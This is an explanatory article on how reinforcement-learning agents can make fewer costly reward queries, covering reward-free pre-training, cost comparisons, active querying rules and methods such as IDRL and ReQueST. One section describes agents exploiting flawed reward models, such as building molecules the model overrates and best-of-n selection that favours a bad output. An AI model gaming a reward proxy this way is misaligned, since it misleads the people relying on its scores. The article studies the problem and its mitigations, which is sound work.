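# Reward-query efficiency in reinforcement learning and the value of pre-training before a reward is given

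## What is a reward query, and how is it counted?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns how to act by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment (a video game, a simulated body, a real room), observes the result, and receives numbers called rewards that rate how well it is doing. Over many attempts it shifts towards the actions that bring more reward. This training requires both interaction with the environment and evaluations of how well the agent is achieving what the designer wants. A reward query is one such evaluation. In a video game, evaluations take almost no extra effort because the software that runs the game also keeps the score. When a person has to watch and judge, or a laboratory has to run a test, an evaluation can take far more time or money than the action it evaluates. It may then be better to let the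 agent explore for a long time without rewards and ask for evaluations only afterwards. Researchers call that early stage reward-free pre-training.

### A robot on 25 squares

Suppose a small household robot moves around a floor of 25 squares, arranged five by five. It starts on a charging dock in one corner. Its owner wants it to stand on one particular square, where it will be out of the way, but has not told it which one.

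The state describes the robot's situation at a given moment, which here is the square it stands on. The robot has five possible actions, since it can move one square in any of four directions or stay put. An environment step is one action together with the observation that follows. An episode ends after 25 steps, when the owner carries the robot back to the dock. A policy is the robot's rule for picking an action in each state. The reward is 1 for every step that ends on the owner's square and 0 for every other step, and the return is the sum of the rewards over the episode. If the owner's square is six moves from the dock, the best policy earns a return of 20, because the first five steps earn nothing and each of the remaining twenty earns 1.

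Together these pieces form a Markov decision process, the standard mathematical model in reinforcement learning. *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (Jin, Simchowitz and colleagues, 2020) defines the episodic version as a set of states, a set of actions, a number of steps per episode H, a reward function r(s, a) with values between 0 and 1, and transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a), the chance of reaching state s′ after taking action a in state s. "Markov" means that this chance depends only on the present state and action. On a dry floor the robot's transition probabilities are all 0 or 1, but on a slippery floor they would lie in between. The value V of a policy is its expected return, and a policy π is epsilon-optimal when V\* − V(π) ≤ ε, where V\* is the best value any policy can reach. With ε = 1, the robot's average return must be at least 19.

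For tasks with no fixed end, the survey *Pretraining in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Xie, Lin and colleagues, 2022) uses the discounted return, which multiplies a reward t steps ahead by γ to the power t, where γ is between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps ahead is multiplied by about 0.37.

### Two budgets behind one function call

The textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* defines the environment as everything outside the agent, and says it produces a reward along with each new situation. The standard software works the same way. In *OpenAI Gym* (2016), the library that became the common interface for such experiments, the program calls a function named "step" with an action and gets back an observation and a reward, so the sample episode of 100 steps comes with 100 rewards. Its successor, described in *Gymnasium* (Towers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2024), keeps this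 arrangement. An ordinary algorithm that runs on this interface cannot take a step without receiving a reward, so a million steps of training are also a million reward queries.

The mathematics doesn't require transitions and rewards to be queried together. Towers and colleagues also describe a second interface in which the two functions are separate, so a program could call the transition function a million times and the reward function a thousand. The robot's transitions and rewards can be separated in the same way, because where a move leads depends on the floor and the wheels, while the reward depends on what the owner wants. The robot can therefore drive around all night and learn the floor without any input from the owner.

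Theorists have also tended to count environment interaction and reward queries together. Jin and colleagues measure efficiency in episodes and remark that learning the reward is typically not the statistical barrier, because an agent that explores properly visits every state that matters often enough to learn its rewards too. That holds as long as the agent observes a reward on each visit without a separate query.

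A missing reward is different from a reward of zero. *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues, 2025) studies a model in which a monitor determines whether the agent sees the reward. When the monitor hides it, the agent gets a blank symbol instead of a number. In the paper's example, a human supervisor leaves and the agent stops seeing rewards, but the task hasn't changed, because the supervisor would still give the same rewards if present. *Beyond Optimism* (2024) contrasts this with sparse rewards, where the agent observes a reward at every step but nearly all of them are zero. If the robot crosses five new squares and receives five zeros, it has ruled out all five, whereas if it crosses them while the owner is out, it has ruled out none. A sparse-reward task can therefore use as many reward queries as a dense one, because each observed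 zero still counts as a query.

In *Active Reinforcement Learning* (Krueger, Evans and colleagues, 2020), the agent chooses an action at each step and also chooses whether to observe the reward. Each observation has a query cost c. The agent's goal is to maximise its total reward, including the rewards it never observed, minus its total query cost. It can learn the transitions at no cost. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) describes a similar setting, semi-supervised reinforcement learning, in which the agent sees its reward on only a small fraction of steps or episodes but has to do well on all of them. In the version where the agent picks which rewards to see, the aim is to economise on both feedback requests and total training time.

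An agent can make far fewer reward queries than it takes steps. Kong and Yang (2023), in *Provably Feedback-Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Active Reward Learning*, note that asking a human teacher in every round requires as many queries as steps. They contrast this with a system that learned complex tasks from roughly 100 to 1,000 queries over about a million steps, or one query for every 1,000 to 10,000 steps. Zhang, Chaudhari and da Silva (2026), in *Uncertainty-Guided Reward Labeling for Reinforcement Learning under Limited Feedback*, say that the bottleneck in learning from collected data often shifts from gathering the data to acquiring the rewards.

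### The forms a query can take

The most direct reward query requests a score for a single step. In Kong and Yang's setting, the teacher labels one state and action "good" or "bad". A success label covers a whole episode, such as whether a robot managed a backflip. In a preference query, the teacher chooses the better of two behaviours. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues used comparisons between pairs of trajectory segments (stretches of the agent's behaviour) and needed feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions with its environment.

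Query counts alone don't show which of these methods is most efficient. Suppose the robot already knows the floor and the owner always answers truthfully. With step scores, the robot can ask about one square at a time and needs at most 24 answers, because the last square follows by elimination. With success labels, it can plan a route through all 25 squares, drive along the first 13, stop there, and ask whether it stood on the right square at any point. Each answer cuts the candidates roughly in half, so five labels are enough. But the owner then has to watch five whole episodes, or 125 steps, instead of judging 24 single steps. Which method is less work for the owner depends on how much effort each kind of answer takes, which the counts of 5 and 24 don't measure.

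Using only five labels also depended on planning the episodes carefully. After an aimless episode, a "yes" doesn't show which of the visited squares earned it. A comparison shows which of two episodes was better but not by how much, and it gives a tie if both miss the square.

Even a count of step scores needs a stated unit. In *Which Rewards Matter?*, Chaudhari, Thomas and colleagues (2025) separate the labelling budget from the size of the data set and count the budget in states, so labelling one state labels every sample that starts there. Zhang and colleagues' method instead picks one transition at a time to label. If the robot has stored 1,000 episodes, it holds 25,000 transitions over 25 squares. A budget of 25 labels then covers all of the data if counted in states, but only a thousandth of it if counted in transitions.

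Kong and Yang allow for a teacher who is right only some of the time, say 80%. If the errors are independent, asking the same question three times and taking the majority answer raises the accuracy to about 90%, but it counts as three queries.

Two kinds of number used as rewards in training do not count as queries. The first is the output of a reward model, a learned function that predicts the true reward. Zhang and colleagues fit such a model to every reward they have queried, each of which does count, and use its predictions as rewards for the rest of the data. The second is intrinsic reward, which the agent computes for itself, for example for novelty.

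### Exploring first and asking later

Once the budgets are separate, the agent can use them at different times. *URLB* (Laskin, Yarats and colleagues, 2021), a benchmark for this kind of training, describes the usual two stages. In the first, pre-training, the agent acts, sees the next observation, stores what happened, and trains its neural networks on an intrinsic reward. In the second, fine-tuning, it is given a downstream task, which is a reward function it had no access to before. It starts with a copy of the pre-trained networks and an empty store of experience, and trains with the task's reward at every step. The benchmark allows up to 2,000,000 steps of pre-training and 100,000 of fine-tuning, so an agent that uses both in full receives the task's reward on slightly under 5% of its steps. Each simulated body in the benchmark has four tasks, and all four can start from the same pre-trained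 agent.

In Jin and colleagues' setting, the agent explores for a set number of episodes without reward, then receives a complete reward function and may not interact with the environment again. Since the whole function arrives at once, there are no queries to count. Kong and Yang keep the same exploration stage, but their agent learns the reward by choosing state-action pairs from its stored experience and asking a person about each. The robot, for example, would drive around overnight and ask a few questions in the morning. If the owner later prefers a different square, the robot only needs to repeat the questions.

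Xie and colleagues also count learning from logged data as pre-training, provided it uses no task-specific reward.

### A worked ledger

Suppose three agents train for the same task, at invented prices of $0.00001 per environment step and $0.05 per query. Agent A learns in the ordinary way. Agent B pre-trains without reward for 2,000,000 steps and then fine-tunes for 50,000. Agent C takes as many steps as A but requests only 1,000 comparisons.

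| Agent | Environment steps | Reward queries | Cost of steps | Cost of queries | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 step scores | $10.00 | $50,000 | $50,010.00 |
| B | 2,050,000 | 50,000 step scores | $20.50 | $2,500 | $2,520.50 |
| C | 1,000,000 | 1,000 comparisons | $10.00 | $50 | $60.00 |

Nearly all of A's cost comes from queries. B takes about twice as many steps as A but costs about a twentieth as much. If queries are free, as in a video game, B is the most expensive at 20.50 dollars, while A and C cost 10 dollars each. B uses 1,050,000 more steps than A and 950,000 fewer queries, so it is cheaper than A when a query costs more than about 1.1 times as much as a step. Even when queries are free, B can be cheaper than A over several tasks in the same environment, because it pre-trains only once. For three tasks, B would cost 21.50 dollars and A would cost 30.

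C's figure may be too low, because the ledger lists the same 5-cent price for a comparison as for a step score, and watching two stretches of behaviour probably takes longer than scoring one moment. But a comparison would have to cost about 2.51 dollars, fifty times the assumed price, before C became as expensive as B.

These comparisons cover only cost, and the agents may not perform equally well. For B, the natural control is an agent that skips pre-training and learns from the same 50,000 rewarded steps. It would cost 2,500.50 dollars, so B's pre-training is worthwhile only if it improves the final policy enough to justify another 20 dollars. Laskin and colleagues include a similar control in their benchmark, an agent that starts from randomly initialized networks and gets only the rewarded steps.

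The choice between A and C can depend on how good a policy the buyer wants. *Benchmarking Quantum Reinforcement Learning* (2025) shows two learning curves in which one algorithm is the first to reach one performance threshold but seems never to reach another that its rival does reach. Sample complexity is the number of interactions needed to reach a stated performance, so the first algorithm's sample complexity at that second threshold is infinite. Suppose A's training leaves the household robot with an average return of 19.5 out of 20, and C's leaves it with 12. An owner content with 10 should choose C and save 49,950 dollars. For an owner who wants at least 19, C has not yet produced a usable robot, and the 60 dollars is only what it has cost so far.

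## Why does it matter to make fewer reward queries?

Reward queries can take a lot of a person's time. If someone needs two seconds to score one step, the million queries that Agent A makes in the ledger above would take them about 556 hours, or nearly fourteen 40-hour weeks. Agent C's 1,000 comparisons, at ten seconds each, would take less than three hours.

The person may also have to start again for the next agent. In image classification, researchers can label a set of pictures once and train many models on it. Arbital's *Efficient feedback*, an essay by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, explains why this often fails when people rate behaviour instead. In his example, people rate the answers given by a question-answering system, but a different system will give different answers. The same system also changes as it trains, so the old ratings gradually stop applying. In an interactive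 environment, each agent's actions also lead it into situations that other agents may never meet. Christiano therefore treats the cost of feedback as a limit on which training methods are practical, especially those that rely on a lot of human supervision.

### When the reward is a simulation or an experiment

Some of the most resource-intensive reward queries involve no human judgement. In *Actively Learning Costly Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, Eberhard, Metni and colleagues (2022) trained an agent to reduce the drag on an aircraft wing section by blowing air out through its surface or sucking it in. The agent adjusts 30 numbers that set the strength of the blowing or suction along the wing, changing at most one per step. Its reward is the drop in drag after each change, so its return over an episode is the drag at the start minus the drag at the end.

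This reward has an exact definition, but calculating it requires simulating the airflow. One simulation takes about ten minutes on a single processor core and two to three minutes on four, and adding more cores hardly helps. Training ran for 300,000 episodes of 30 steps, so it needed 9 million rewards. Running a simulation for each one in turn, at two and a half minutes each, would have taken about 43 years. Eberhard and colleagues ran only about 3,000 simulations, or roughly five days' worth, and used a reward model for the other rewards. The agent found settings with clearly lower drag than the uniform setting it started from.

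The factor of 3,000 is a saving in queries. The saving in time wasn't measured, and it also depends on how long the reward model takes to train. Nobody ran the 43-year version, which might have found something better. The factor also varies a lot between tasks. When the same researchers trained an agent to improve the electronic properties of molecules, they used about 4,000 true evaluations alongside 25,000 predictions, a factor of about six.

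Chemists face the same problem outside reinforcement learning. *Oracle-Budgeted Molecular Optimization with Short-Term Graph Memory* (2026) counts only evaluations, not proposed molecules, against its budget, because one evaluation can be a laboratory test or a synthesis that costs orders of magnitude more than a proposal. *Sample Efficient Generative Optimization for Molecular Design* (Kopf, Nevado and Schwaller, 2026) reports state-of-the-art results on a standard benchmark with a tenth of the evaluations that other methods use.

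### Paying for a better judge

A designer who needs fewer queries can use a slower, more accurate evaluation for each one. In drug design, the usual quick evaluation is docking, a computer estimate of how well a molecule fits a protein. Eckmann, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *MF-LAL*, note that molecules with high docking scores often show no activity in real experiments. Simulations of binding free energy, which follow the motion of the atoms, predict activity better but take too much computation to run on every candidate. MF-LAL combines evaluations that differ in accuracy and in the computation they need. On two proteins, it produced molecules with binding free energy scores about 50% better than those of molecules from other methods.

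Christiano made a general version of this argument in 2016, when he proposed research on semi-supervised reinforcement learning, where the algorithm receives rewards on only some episodes. The more efficiently it learns from those few rewards, the more resources we can spend determining each one. Christiano had in mind tasks that take a long time to judge well. If an action's effects take 40 years to unfold, training can't wait for them, so the judge has to predict them, and a careful prediction takes time.

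If one judgement takes k times the resources of one run of the policy, and the judge sees a fraction f of the runs, then training takes on average 1 + kf times the resources of running the policy alone. When k is 10, judging every run multiplies the resources needed by eleven, while judging one run in ten only doubles them. Christiano argues that training should consult such a judge on less than a tenth of the policy's runs, so that judging takes fewer resources than acting. By the same reasoning, an algorithm that needs a reward on only one run in a thousand can use a judge that takes a thousand times the resources of the policy.

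This assumes that the agent needs the same number of runs however few rewards it sees, which is probably too optimistic. If seeing a tenth of the rewards tripled the number of runs needed, the total cost would be 6 instead of 2, still well below 11. With six times as many runs, the total would be 12, and the advantage would be gone.

### When a program computes the reward

Making fewer reward queries matters little if a program can compute the reward almost instantly. Eberhard and colleagues say that rewards in the standard simulated benchmarks are well defined and quick to compute. If computing the reward takes 1% of the training time, removing every query saves at most 1%. Replacing the true reward with a model can also make the result worse. On two molecular scores that take almost no time to compute, their agent did worse with a reward model fitted once at the start than with the true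 score. An agent whose reward model received new labels during training did about as well as one with the true score. The researchers used these scores only to test the method. For anyone who wanted to optimise them, the reward model would have been wasted effort.

This objection is right about video games and most simulated benchmarks, where saving queries can't justify reward-free pre-training. It is weaker when the reward program takes little compute but measures only a proxy for what the designer wants. Docking takes little enough compute that a chemist could run it on every candidate, but the chemist would still need better evaluations to find out which molecules work.

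### How an agent exploits a reward model

A more serious objection is that making fewer queries usually means relying more on a reward model. The model is wrong in some situations, and training can steer the agent towards them.

The experiments by Eberhard and colleagues include a case of this. The agent built a molecule over 40 steps, aiming for a high drug-likeness score. In one version of the experiment, the researchers froze the reward model after its initial training on about 134,000 molecules, none with more than nine atoms other than hydrogen. As the agent trained, it built molecules with many more atoms than that, and the model's predictions for them were unreliable and sometimes too high. The agent had no access to the true score, so it learned to build molecules that the model rated highly but that were not drug-like. In the task on electronic properties, where the agent could make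 only five changes to an existing molecule, a frozen model did as well as an updated one. The researchers think this is probably because five changes can't take the agent far from the molecules in the original data.

The frozen model failed even with 134,000 labels, so having many labels doesn't prevent failure if the agent can leave the region they cover. The paper's count of about 4,000 true evaluations for the molecule-building tasks seems to exclude those labels, since 400 new molecules at each of ten updates already account for the total.

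A reward model can be useful on ordinary behaviour and still give its highest score to a bad output. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example with three possible outputs. The first two each appear 49% of the time and have true quality 0.9 and 0.6. The third appears 2% of the time and has true quality 0.4. The reward model scores them 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64, so it ranks the two common outputs correctly but puts the rare, worst output first.

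Now suppose a system draws several outputs and keeps the one with the highest predicted reward. More draws mean stronger optimisation. The averages follow from the example's numbers:

| Outputs drawn | Average predicted reward | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.74 |
| 4 | 0.61 | 0.84 |
| 20 | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| 100 | 0.64 | 0.47 |

With four draws, the reward model helps because it usually picks the best output over the middling one. With a hundred draws, the bad output almost always appears at least once, and the system picks it whenever it appears. The predicted reward rises throughout, so someone who looked only at that column would wrongly conclude that the system was steadily improving.

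Not every error has this effect. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that a reward model that overrates everything by the same amount still ranks behaviours correctly, so optimisation does no harm. The harmful errors are those that rate the behaviours optimisation selects too highly relative to others.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, measured how much optimisation a given number of comparison labels can support, using answers written by a language model. A large reward model stood in for the human judge and supplied 600 to 300,000 comparisons. The researchers trained smaller reward models on these and used them to pick the best of up to 8,192 answers. They write M for the number of comparisons and K for the amount of optimisation, measured by how far the final choice of answers departs from the original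 one. The gain in true reward grows roughly as the square root of log M or of K, whichever is smaller.

The logarithm comes from a short argument. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, and the labels carry no information about any others. If true rewards follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, even the best of 2M answers is only expected to lie so far above the average. The resulting limit on the gain, in its most generous form, is

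gain ≤ σ √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2M)}).

With 600 comparisons, the labels allow a gain of at most 3.8 standard deviations, and with 300,000 they allow at most 5.2. In the experiments with the smallest reward model, the square root of log M explained 99.2% of the variation in the best true reward reached and log M explained 99.0%, which is too close to show which fits better. Growth in direct proportion to M explained only 57%.

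Cutting the labels by a factor of 500 lowers the ceiling by only about a quarter, which is encouraging for anyone who wants to make fewer reward queries. But K has to come down along with log M, so an agent with few labels has to stop optimising earlier or risk the decline in the table's last rows. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) likewise found that the exploitation was more apparent when the reward model had less training data, although in some runs true reward fell from the start even with a large data set.

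### Continuing to ask during training

Aouad and colleagues collected all their comparisons before optimising. The usual reply to the objection is to save some queries for later, when the agent has reached behaviours that the first labels didn't cover. Querying one of these behaviours exposes its false high score, and the updated reward model stops rewarding the behaviour. In the wing experiment, Eberhard and colleagues retrained the reward model every 10,000 episodes with new simulations of settings the agent had tried. Drag fell sharply after these updates, especially early in training. With a frozen reward model, the agent barely improved on the uniform setting.

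Updating the model both adds queries and spreads them out, so that comparison can't separate the two effects. *Online Surrogate Repair* (Feng, Torr and Andreis, 2026) held the number of queries fixed. In 20 artificial design problems, an agent built on a language model searched for 200 rounds, guided by a learned model of the objective. Regret was the gap in true value between the best possible design and the one the search found, on a scale adjusted for each problem. With no queries beyond the initial data, average regret was 0.143. Making 32 true evaluations before the search reduced it to 0.098. Spreading the same number through the search reduced it to 0.055, which is 44% lower than when they were all made beforehand. With noise added to the evaluations, the advantage of spreading them out shrank to 19%.

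Feng and colleagues also found that lowering the average prediction error did little to help the search. A learned model can be accurate almost everywhere and still have one false peak, and a search for the maximum will tend to find it. So it matters which queries the agent makes, as well as when. The researchers haven't tested the method on agents trained by reinforcement learning, where the policy changes in response to the model's errors and may be harder to correct.

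Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, did use reinforcement learning, again on a language model and with a simulated judge. In each of four rounds, they collected comparisons of the current policy's outputs, retrained the reward model, and then trained the policy on it. Exploitation of the reward model decreased from round to round, and keeping the comparisons from all earlier rounds gave the best results. For most versions of the method, the gains became small after the third round, and some exploitation remained after the fourth. Four rounds also use more labels than one, so part of the improvement may come from the extra data.

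Continued querying therefore reduces the problem without removing it, and it uses up some of the queries saved. The designer also needs true evaluations to check the finished policy, because an agent can get a high predicted reward by exploiting the reward model. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends using human judgements held out from training for this check, and those count as queries too.

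An agent that explores before making reward queries must also choose when to make them. If it makes them all right after exploring and then trains on the resulting reward model, that model stays fixed during training. This is safe only if the exploration already reached the kinds of behaviour that training will later favour. The household robot can easily meet this condition, because it can visit all 25 squares overnight. For the wing, Eberhard and colleagues point out that nobody knows beforehand which region of the 30-dimensional space contains the good settings, so it is hard to ensure that the first labels cover that region.

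## How can an agent choose which reward queries to make?

A reward query is worth making if its answer could change the agent's actions and the improvement would be worth more than the query cost. Active reinforcement learning builds this trade-off into the task: the agent earns every reward but must pay a query cost c to see one. Krueger and colleagues call the long-term value of reward information the central question of this setting and explain why it is hard to compute even in very small problems.

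### What one answer is worth

Their smallest problems are multi-armed bandits, in which the agent repeatedly picks one of several options, called arms, and its picks never change the situation. Suppose there are two arms and the agent has T picks left. Arm A always gives a reward of 0.5. Arm B either always gives 0 or always gives 1, with equal probability, and the agent doesn't know which.

If the agent never queries, it expects 0.5 per pull from either arm, or 0.5T in total. Now suppose it pulls B once and pays to see the result. That pull still earns 0.5 on average. Half the time the answer is 1, and the agent stays with B and earns 1 on each of the T − 1 remaining pulls. Otherwise it moves to A and earns 0.5 on each. The average over the remaining pulls is 0.75 instead of 0.5, so

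value of the query = 0.25(T − 1).

The agent should query if c is below this value. At c = 2, the query is worthwhile with ten pulls left but not with eight. Waiting can't help, because the agent learns nothing from a pull without a query and has fewer pulls left in which to use the answer. Krueger and colleagues note that, for the same reason, the best strategy in any such bandit is to query for some number of steps and then stop for good.

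In this example, a single query reveals everything about arm B. When rewards are random, it usually takes more than one. Suppose the agent knows that A's average reward is 0.7, while B gives a reward of 1 with an unknown probability and 0 otherwise. The agent initially considers every probability from 0 to 1 equally likely. Seeing a 1 from B would raise its estimate of B's average reward from 0.5 to 0.67, still below 0.7, and seeing a 0 would lower it. The agent would choose A either way, so a rule that looks only one query ahead gives the query no value and never makes it. But two 1s in a row would raise the estimate to 0.75, and the agent would choose B. Knowing B's true probability would increase the expected reward by 0.045 per pull, or 450 over 10,000 pulls.

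Solving the problem exactly requires considering every sequence of queries and answers. For K arms that pay 0 or 1, the number of situations grows as n to the power 2K, where n is the number of pulls. That is roughly 100 million for two arms and 100 pulls, and 10 to the power 48 for six arms and 10,000 pulls. The agent also cannot score each arm separately and pick the highest, because the choice between two arms can depend on what it believes about a third.

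*Active Reinforcement Learning with Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (Schulze and Evans, 2018) explains a more basic problem with standard exploration methods such as optimism and Thompson sampling: they never query the reward. Optimism adds a bonus to uncertain rewards, and Thompson sampling draws one plausible set of rewards at random. Both then act as if the resulting rewards were true, and an agent that treats its rewards as known has no reason to query them. Learning the value of each choice by trial and error doesn't help either, since an action with a query always earns c less than the same action without one.

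Krueger and colleagues proposed the mind-changing cost heuristic. It estimates how many queries in a row would bring the second-best arm level with the best one, and multiplies that number by the query cost, c. The agent queries if the result is smaller than a tuning constant times the reward it expects to lose by committing to its favourite arm now. In the example with random rewards, the expected loss is 450, so with the constant set to 1 the agent would start querying unless the query cost was in the hundreds. In tests over 10,000 pulls, with query costs of 2 and 50, the heuristic never quite beat the other methods, but its performance held up better when the cost changed.

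### Rewards that cannot change a decision

When a task has many states, the agent must also choose where to query. Schulze and Evans illustrate this with two small tasks in which the agent knows where every action leads but doesn't know the rewards. Only one state, the fork, offers a choice between two actions.

In "Late Fork", the choice comes at the end. Suppose the agent takes four forced steps with rewards r₁ to r₄ and then chooses between a reward x and a reward y. Its two possible returns are r₁ + r₂ + r₃ + r₄ + x and r₁ + r₂ + r₃ + r₄ + y. The first four rewards appear in both, so they can't affect the choice, however large or uncertain they are. The agent should query only at the fork. In "Early Fork", the choice comes first and each branch has its own series of rewards. Any of these rewards can affect the choice, so the agent should query everywhere.

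The two tasks call for different queries because their layouts differ, and an agent can learn a layout without seeing any rewards. Krueger and colleagues point out that the best agent will sometimes learn the transitions before it learns anything about the reward, so that it can choose better queries. This is a reason to explore before querying even when the penalty for a query is fairly small. The agent can't know that a query in a certain state would be wasted until it has found that every route passes through that state.

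Krueger and colleagues tested rules that estimate the value of knowing each reward separately, by comparing an agent that knows it with one that doesn't. In a task with many unavoidable states, these rules did better than rules that query every state equally often. In a chain of ten states with a reward only at the end, they did worse because they made more queries than the extra reward could justify. When each query carried a penalty of 10, an agent that never queried did remarkably well on the chain. The researchers warn against treating these small experiments as a rigorous evaluation.

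Schulze and Evans built a planner, BAMCP++, that simulates possible futures, including those in which the agent queries a reward and later uses the answer to earn more. Most simulated futures that begin with a query look bad, because the query cost is subtracted immediately and the agent benefits only if it uses the answer well afterwards. In a two-armed bandit with 15 pulls, the planner still wrongly estimated a higher return for not querying after 100,000 simulations. Schulze and Evans compared it with the mind-changing heuristic and with a much simpler rule, First-N, which queries each action in each state the first N times the agent takes it. The table gives average returns after query costs. The maximum return in the fork tasks is 1 per episode, and each query cost 0.5.

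| Task | BAMCP++ | First-N | Mind-changing heuristic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 random tasks | 60.2 | 55.7 | 48.5 |
| Late Fork, 30 episodes | 27.4 | 25.6 | 25.7 |
| Late Fork, 50 episodes | 43.5 | 45.2 | 42.1 |
| Early Fork, 30 episodes | 23.8 | 23.7 | 22.8 |
| Early Fork, 50 episodes | 32.9 | 42.9 | 39.3 |

The planner won on the random tasks but lost to First-N on both fork tasks with 50 episodes. A longer task has many more possible futures, but the planner had the same number of simulations to search them. First-N also had more time to benefit from its indiscriminate queries. Schulze and Evans say their tests suited First-N, since every reward was 0 or 1 and the same N worked reasonably well across them. If some rewards were far noisier than others, a fixed N would waste queries on the steady ones or make too few on the noisy ones.

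All of these rules assume that the agent can query any reward it earns. *Beyond Optimism* treats this as a special case of a wider problem, in which the agent may have to do something useless for the task, such as pressing a button, before it can see rewards. Some rewards may stay hidden whatever it does. The algorithm of Kazemipour and colleagues spends some episodes looking for rewards it has never seen. In the others, it acts on what it knows and assumes that any reward it has never seen is the worst possible. It beat the previous best method on 43 of 48 benchmark tasks and matched it on the other five. However, this assumption means that the agent will learn to avoid a hidden reward even if it is the best one.

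### Learning the reward or learning what to do

In larger tasks, researchers replace the value of information with a score that is easier to compute. The simplest rule picks the query whose answer the reward model predicts with the least confidence. This can waste queries on questions whose answers give no information about the reward. Suppose the model assigns a 50% probability to each answer in two preference queries. In the first, the two behaviours are equally good under every reward function still in play, so the person's choice is a coin flip. In the second, half of the remaining reward functions favour one behaviour and half favour the other. The two answers are equally hard to predict, but only the second helps the agent identify the reward function.

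Information gain distinguishes the two cases. It is the uncertainty about the answer minus the uncertainty that would remain if the true reward were known. The coin flip has a gain of 0 bits, and the other query has a gain of 1 bit if the person answers reliably. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) uses this criterion to choose small sets of reward functions from which a designer picks the best. Many systems use a rougher substitute, training several reward models on the same labels and querying where the models disagree most.

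Both rules can still use queries on rewards that don't matter, like those for the forced steps of Late Fork. *Information Directed Reward Learning for Reinforcement Learning* (Lindner, Turchetta and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a robot that fetches food and can ask how much a person likes each of four items. It has time for only four moves, which leaves two routes that could be best. Both pass the cherry and neither reaches the pear, so the robot needs to ask only about the apple and the corn. Under a rule for learning the whole reward, it would ask about all four.

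Their method, IDRL, turns this into a calculation. A policy's expected return G(π) is the sum, over all states, of the reward r(s) times f(s), the discounted number of visits the policy is expected to make to that state. For two policies, the difference is

G(π₁) − G(π₂) = Σ (f₁(s) − f₂(s)) · r(s).

IDRL keeps a set of candidate policies, each the best under some reward function that fits the answers so far. It finds the two policies whose difference in return is most uncertain, then makes the query that should reduce this uncertainty most. The reward of a state that both policies visit equally often does not affect the difference in return.

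Lindner and colleagues tested IDRL on simulated robots that had to move along a corridor and stop at a goal. After 20 queries, they measured regret, here the gap in return between the resulting policy and one trained on the true reward. For a swimming robot, regret was 11.8 with random queries, 13.3 with queries chosen for information gain about the reward, and 2.4 with IDRL. For a four-legged robot, the figures were 15, 17.2 and 2.2. So choosing queries to learn the reward as a whole did no better than choosing them at random. IDRL led to much better policies, though its reward model wasn't necessarily more accurate overall.

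IDRL's advantage was smaller in other tasks. In a driving task, it did only slightly better than plain information gain. On eight standard movement tasks with 1,400 comparisons each, it did better on average but worse than random queries on a few. It also takes about 40 hours of computation for each corridor task, compared with two or three for the simpler rules. The researchers warn that its reward model may not carry over well to another environment, because it learns only what separates good policies in the original one.

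### Queries about invented behaviour

An agent can ask about behaviour it hasn't carried out. *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019) introduced a method for this called ReQueST (reward query synthesis via trajectory optimization). The agent first explores without any reward and learns a model of how the environment responds to its actions. It then uses this model to construct short imaginary episodes, and a user labels each step as good, unsafe or neutral. The agent trains a reward model on the labels and repeats the process until the user is satisfied.

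Each imaginary episode τ maximises J(τ) + λ log p(τ), where J scores how useful the query should be and p is the probability that the learned model gives to the episode. A large λ keeps the episodes realistic. ReQueST uses four versions of J in turn:

- disagreement among several reward models
- high predicted reward, which exposes behaviour that the model overrates
- low predicted reward, which finds examples of unsafe behaviour
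- novelty compared with the episodes already labelled

The high-reward queries directly address exploitation of the reward model. In a navigation task, the first reward model wrongly predicted high reward for continuing past the goal towards the far corner. ReQueST therefore produced queries in that corner, and the simulated user labelled them neutral, which corrected the error before any agent acted on it.

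In this task, the agent started in one corner of a square during training and in the opposite corner, next to a trap, during testing. ReQueST learned to recognise every unsafe state, and its agent never entered the trap. Agents that could ask only about behaviour from the training environment rarely came near the trap before the test. They never completed the task, and 75% of their runs ended in the trap. But the researchers had written the model of movement by hand, so the experiment didn't test whether an agent can learn a good enough model by exploring. When they evaluated the reward models from the original starting corner, ReQueST did the same as the simpler methods or worse.

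ReQueST also did better than the other agents in a car-racing game, where training and test conditions were the same and the agent had learned its model from images. The other agents seldom produced examples of unsafe driving, and ReQueST's performance dropped the most when the researchers removed the low-reward queries. ReQueST worked best in this game with fully realistic episodes, but it needed unrealistic ones in the navigation task. Unrealistic episodes can include states that the agent would rarely reach, but a person may not understand them.

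The labels in these experiments came from a program. In *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback*, Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022) instead got labels from paid contractors, for an agent that had to collect apples in a three-dimensional world without falling off an edge. People also did the exploring, to keep it safe. The agent collected two of the three apples on average, with between 3 and 20 times fewer unsafe acts during training than a standard method. Exploration took 160 person-hours and the reward labels took 10, so halving the number of reward queries in a system like this would save only about 3% of the human work. The researchers also added a hand-written bonus for eating an apple, so the labels didn't define the whole task.

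### Queries about what the policy does now

ReQueST looks for queries far beyond the agent's current behaviour, but *Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2023) argues for staying close to it. The paper tries to explain why, in earlier work, elaborate rules for choosing comparisons often did little better than random choice. It argues that these rules pick behaviour from the agent's whole history, much of which the current policy no longer produces. The answers may improve the reward model overall, but they don't help the policy with the situations it now meets, a problem the paper calls query-policy misalignment.

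The first demonstration used a task where an agent had to cross a square to reach a goal, with eight comparisons in total. Random selection and selection by disagreement both tended to pick stretches of behaviour outside the region that the current policy visited. Selecting only from recent behaviour led to clearly better performance.

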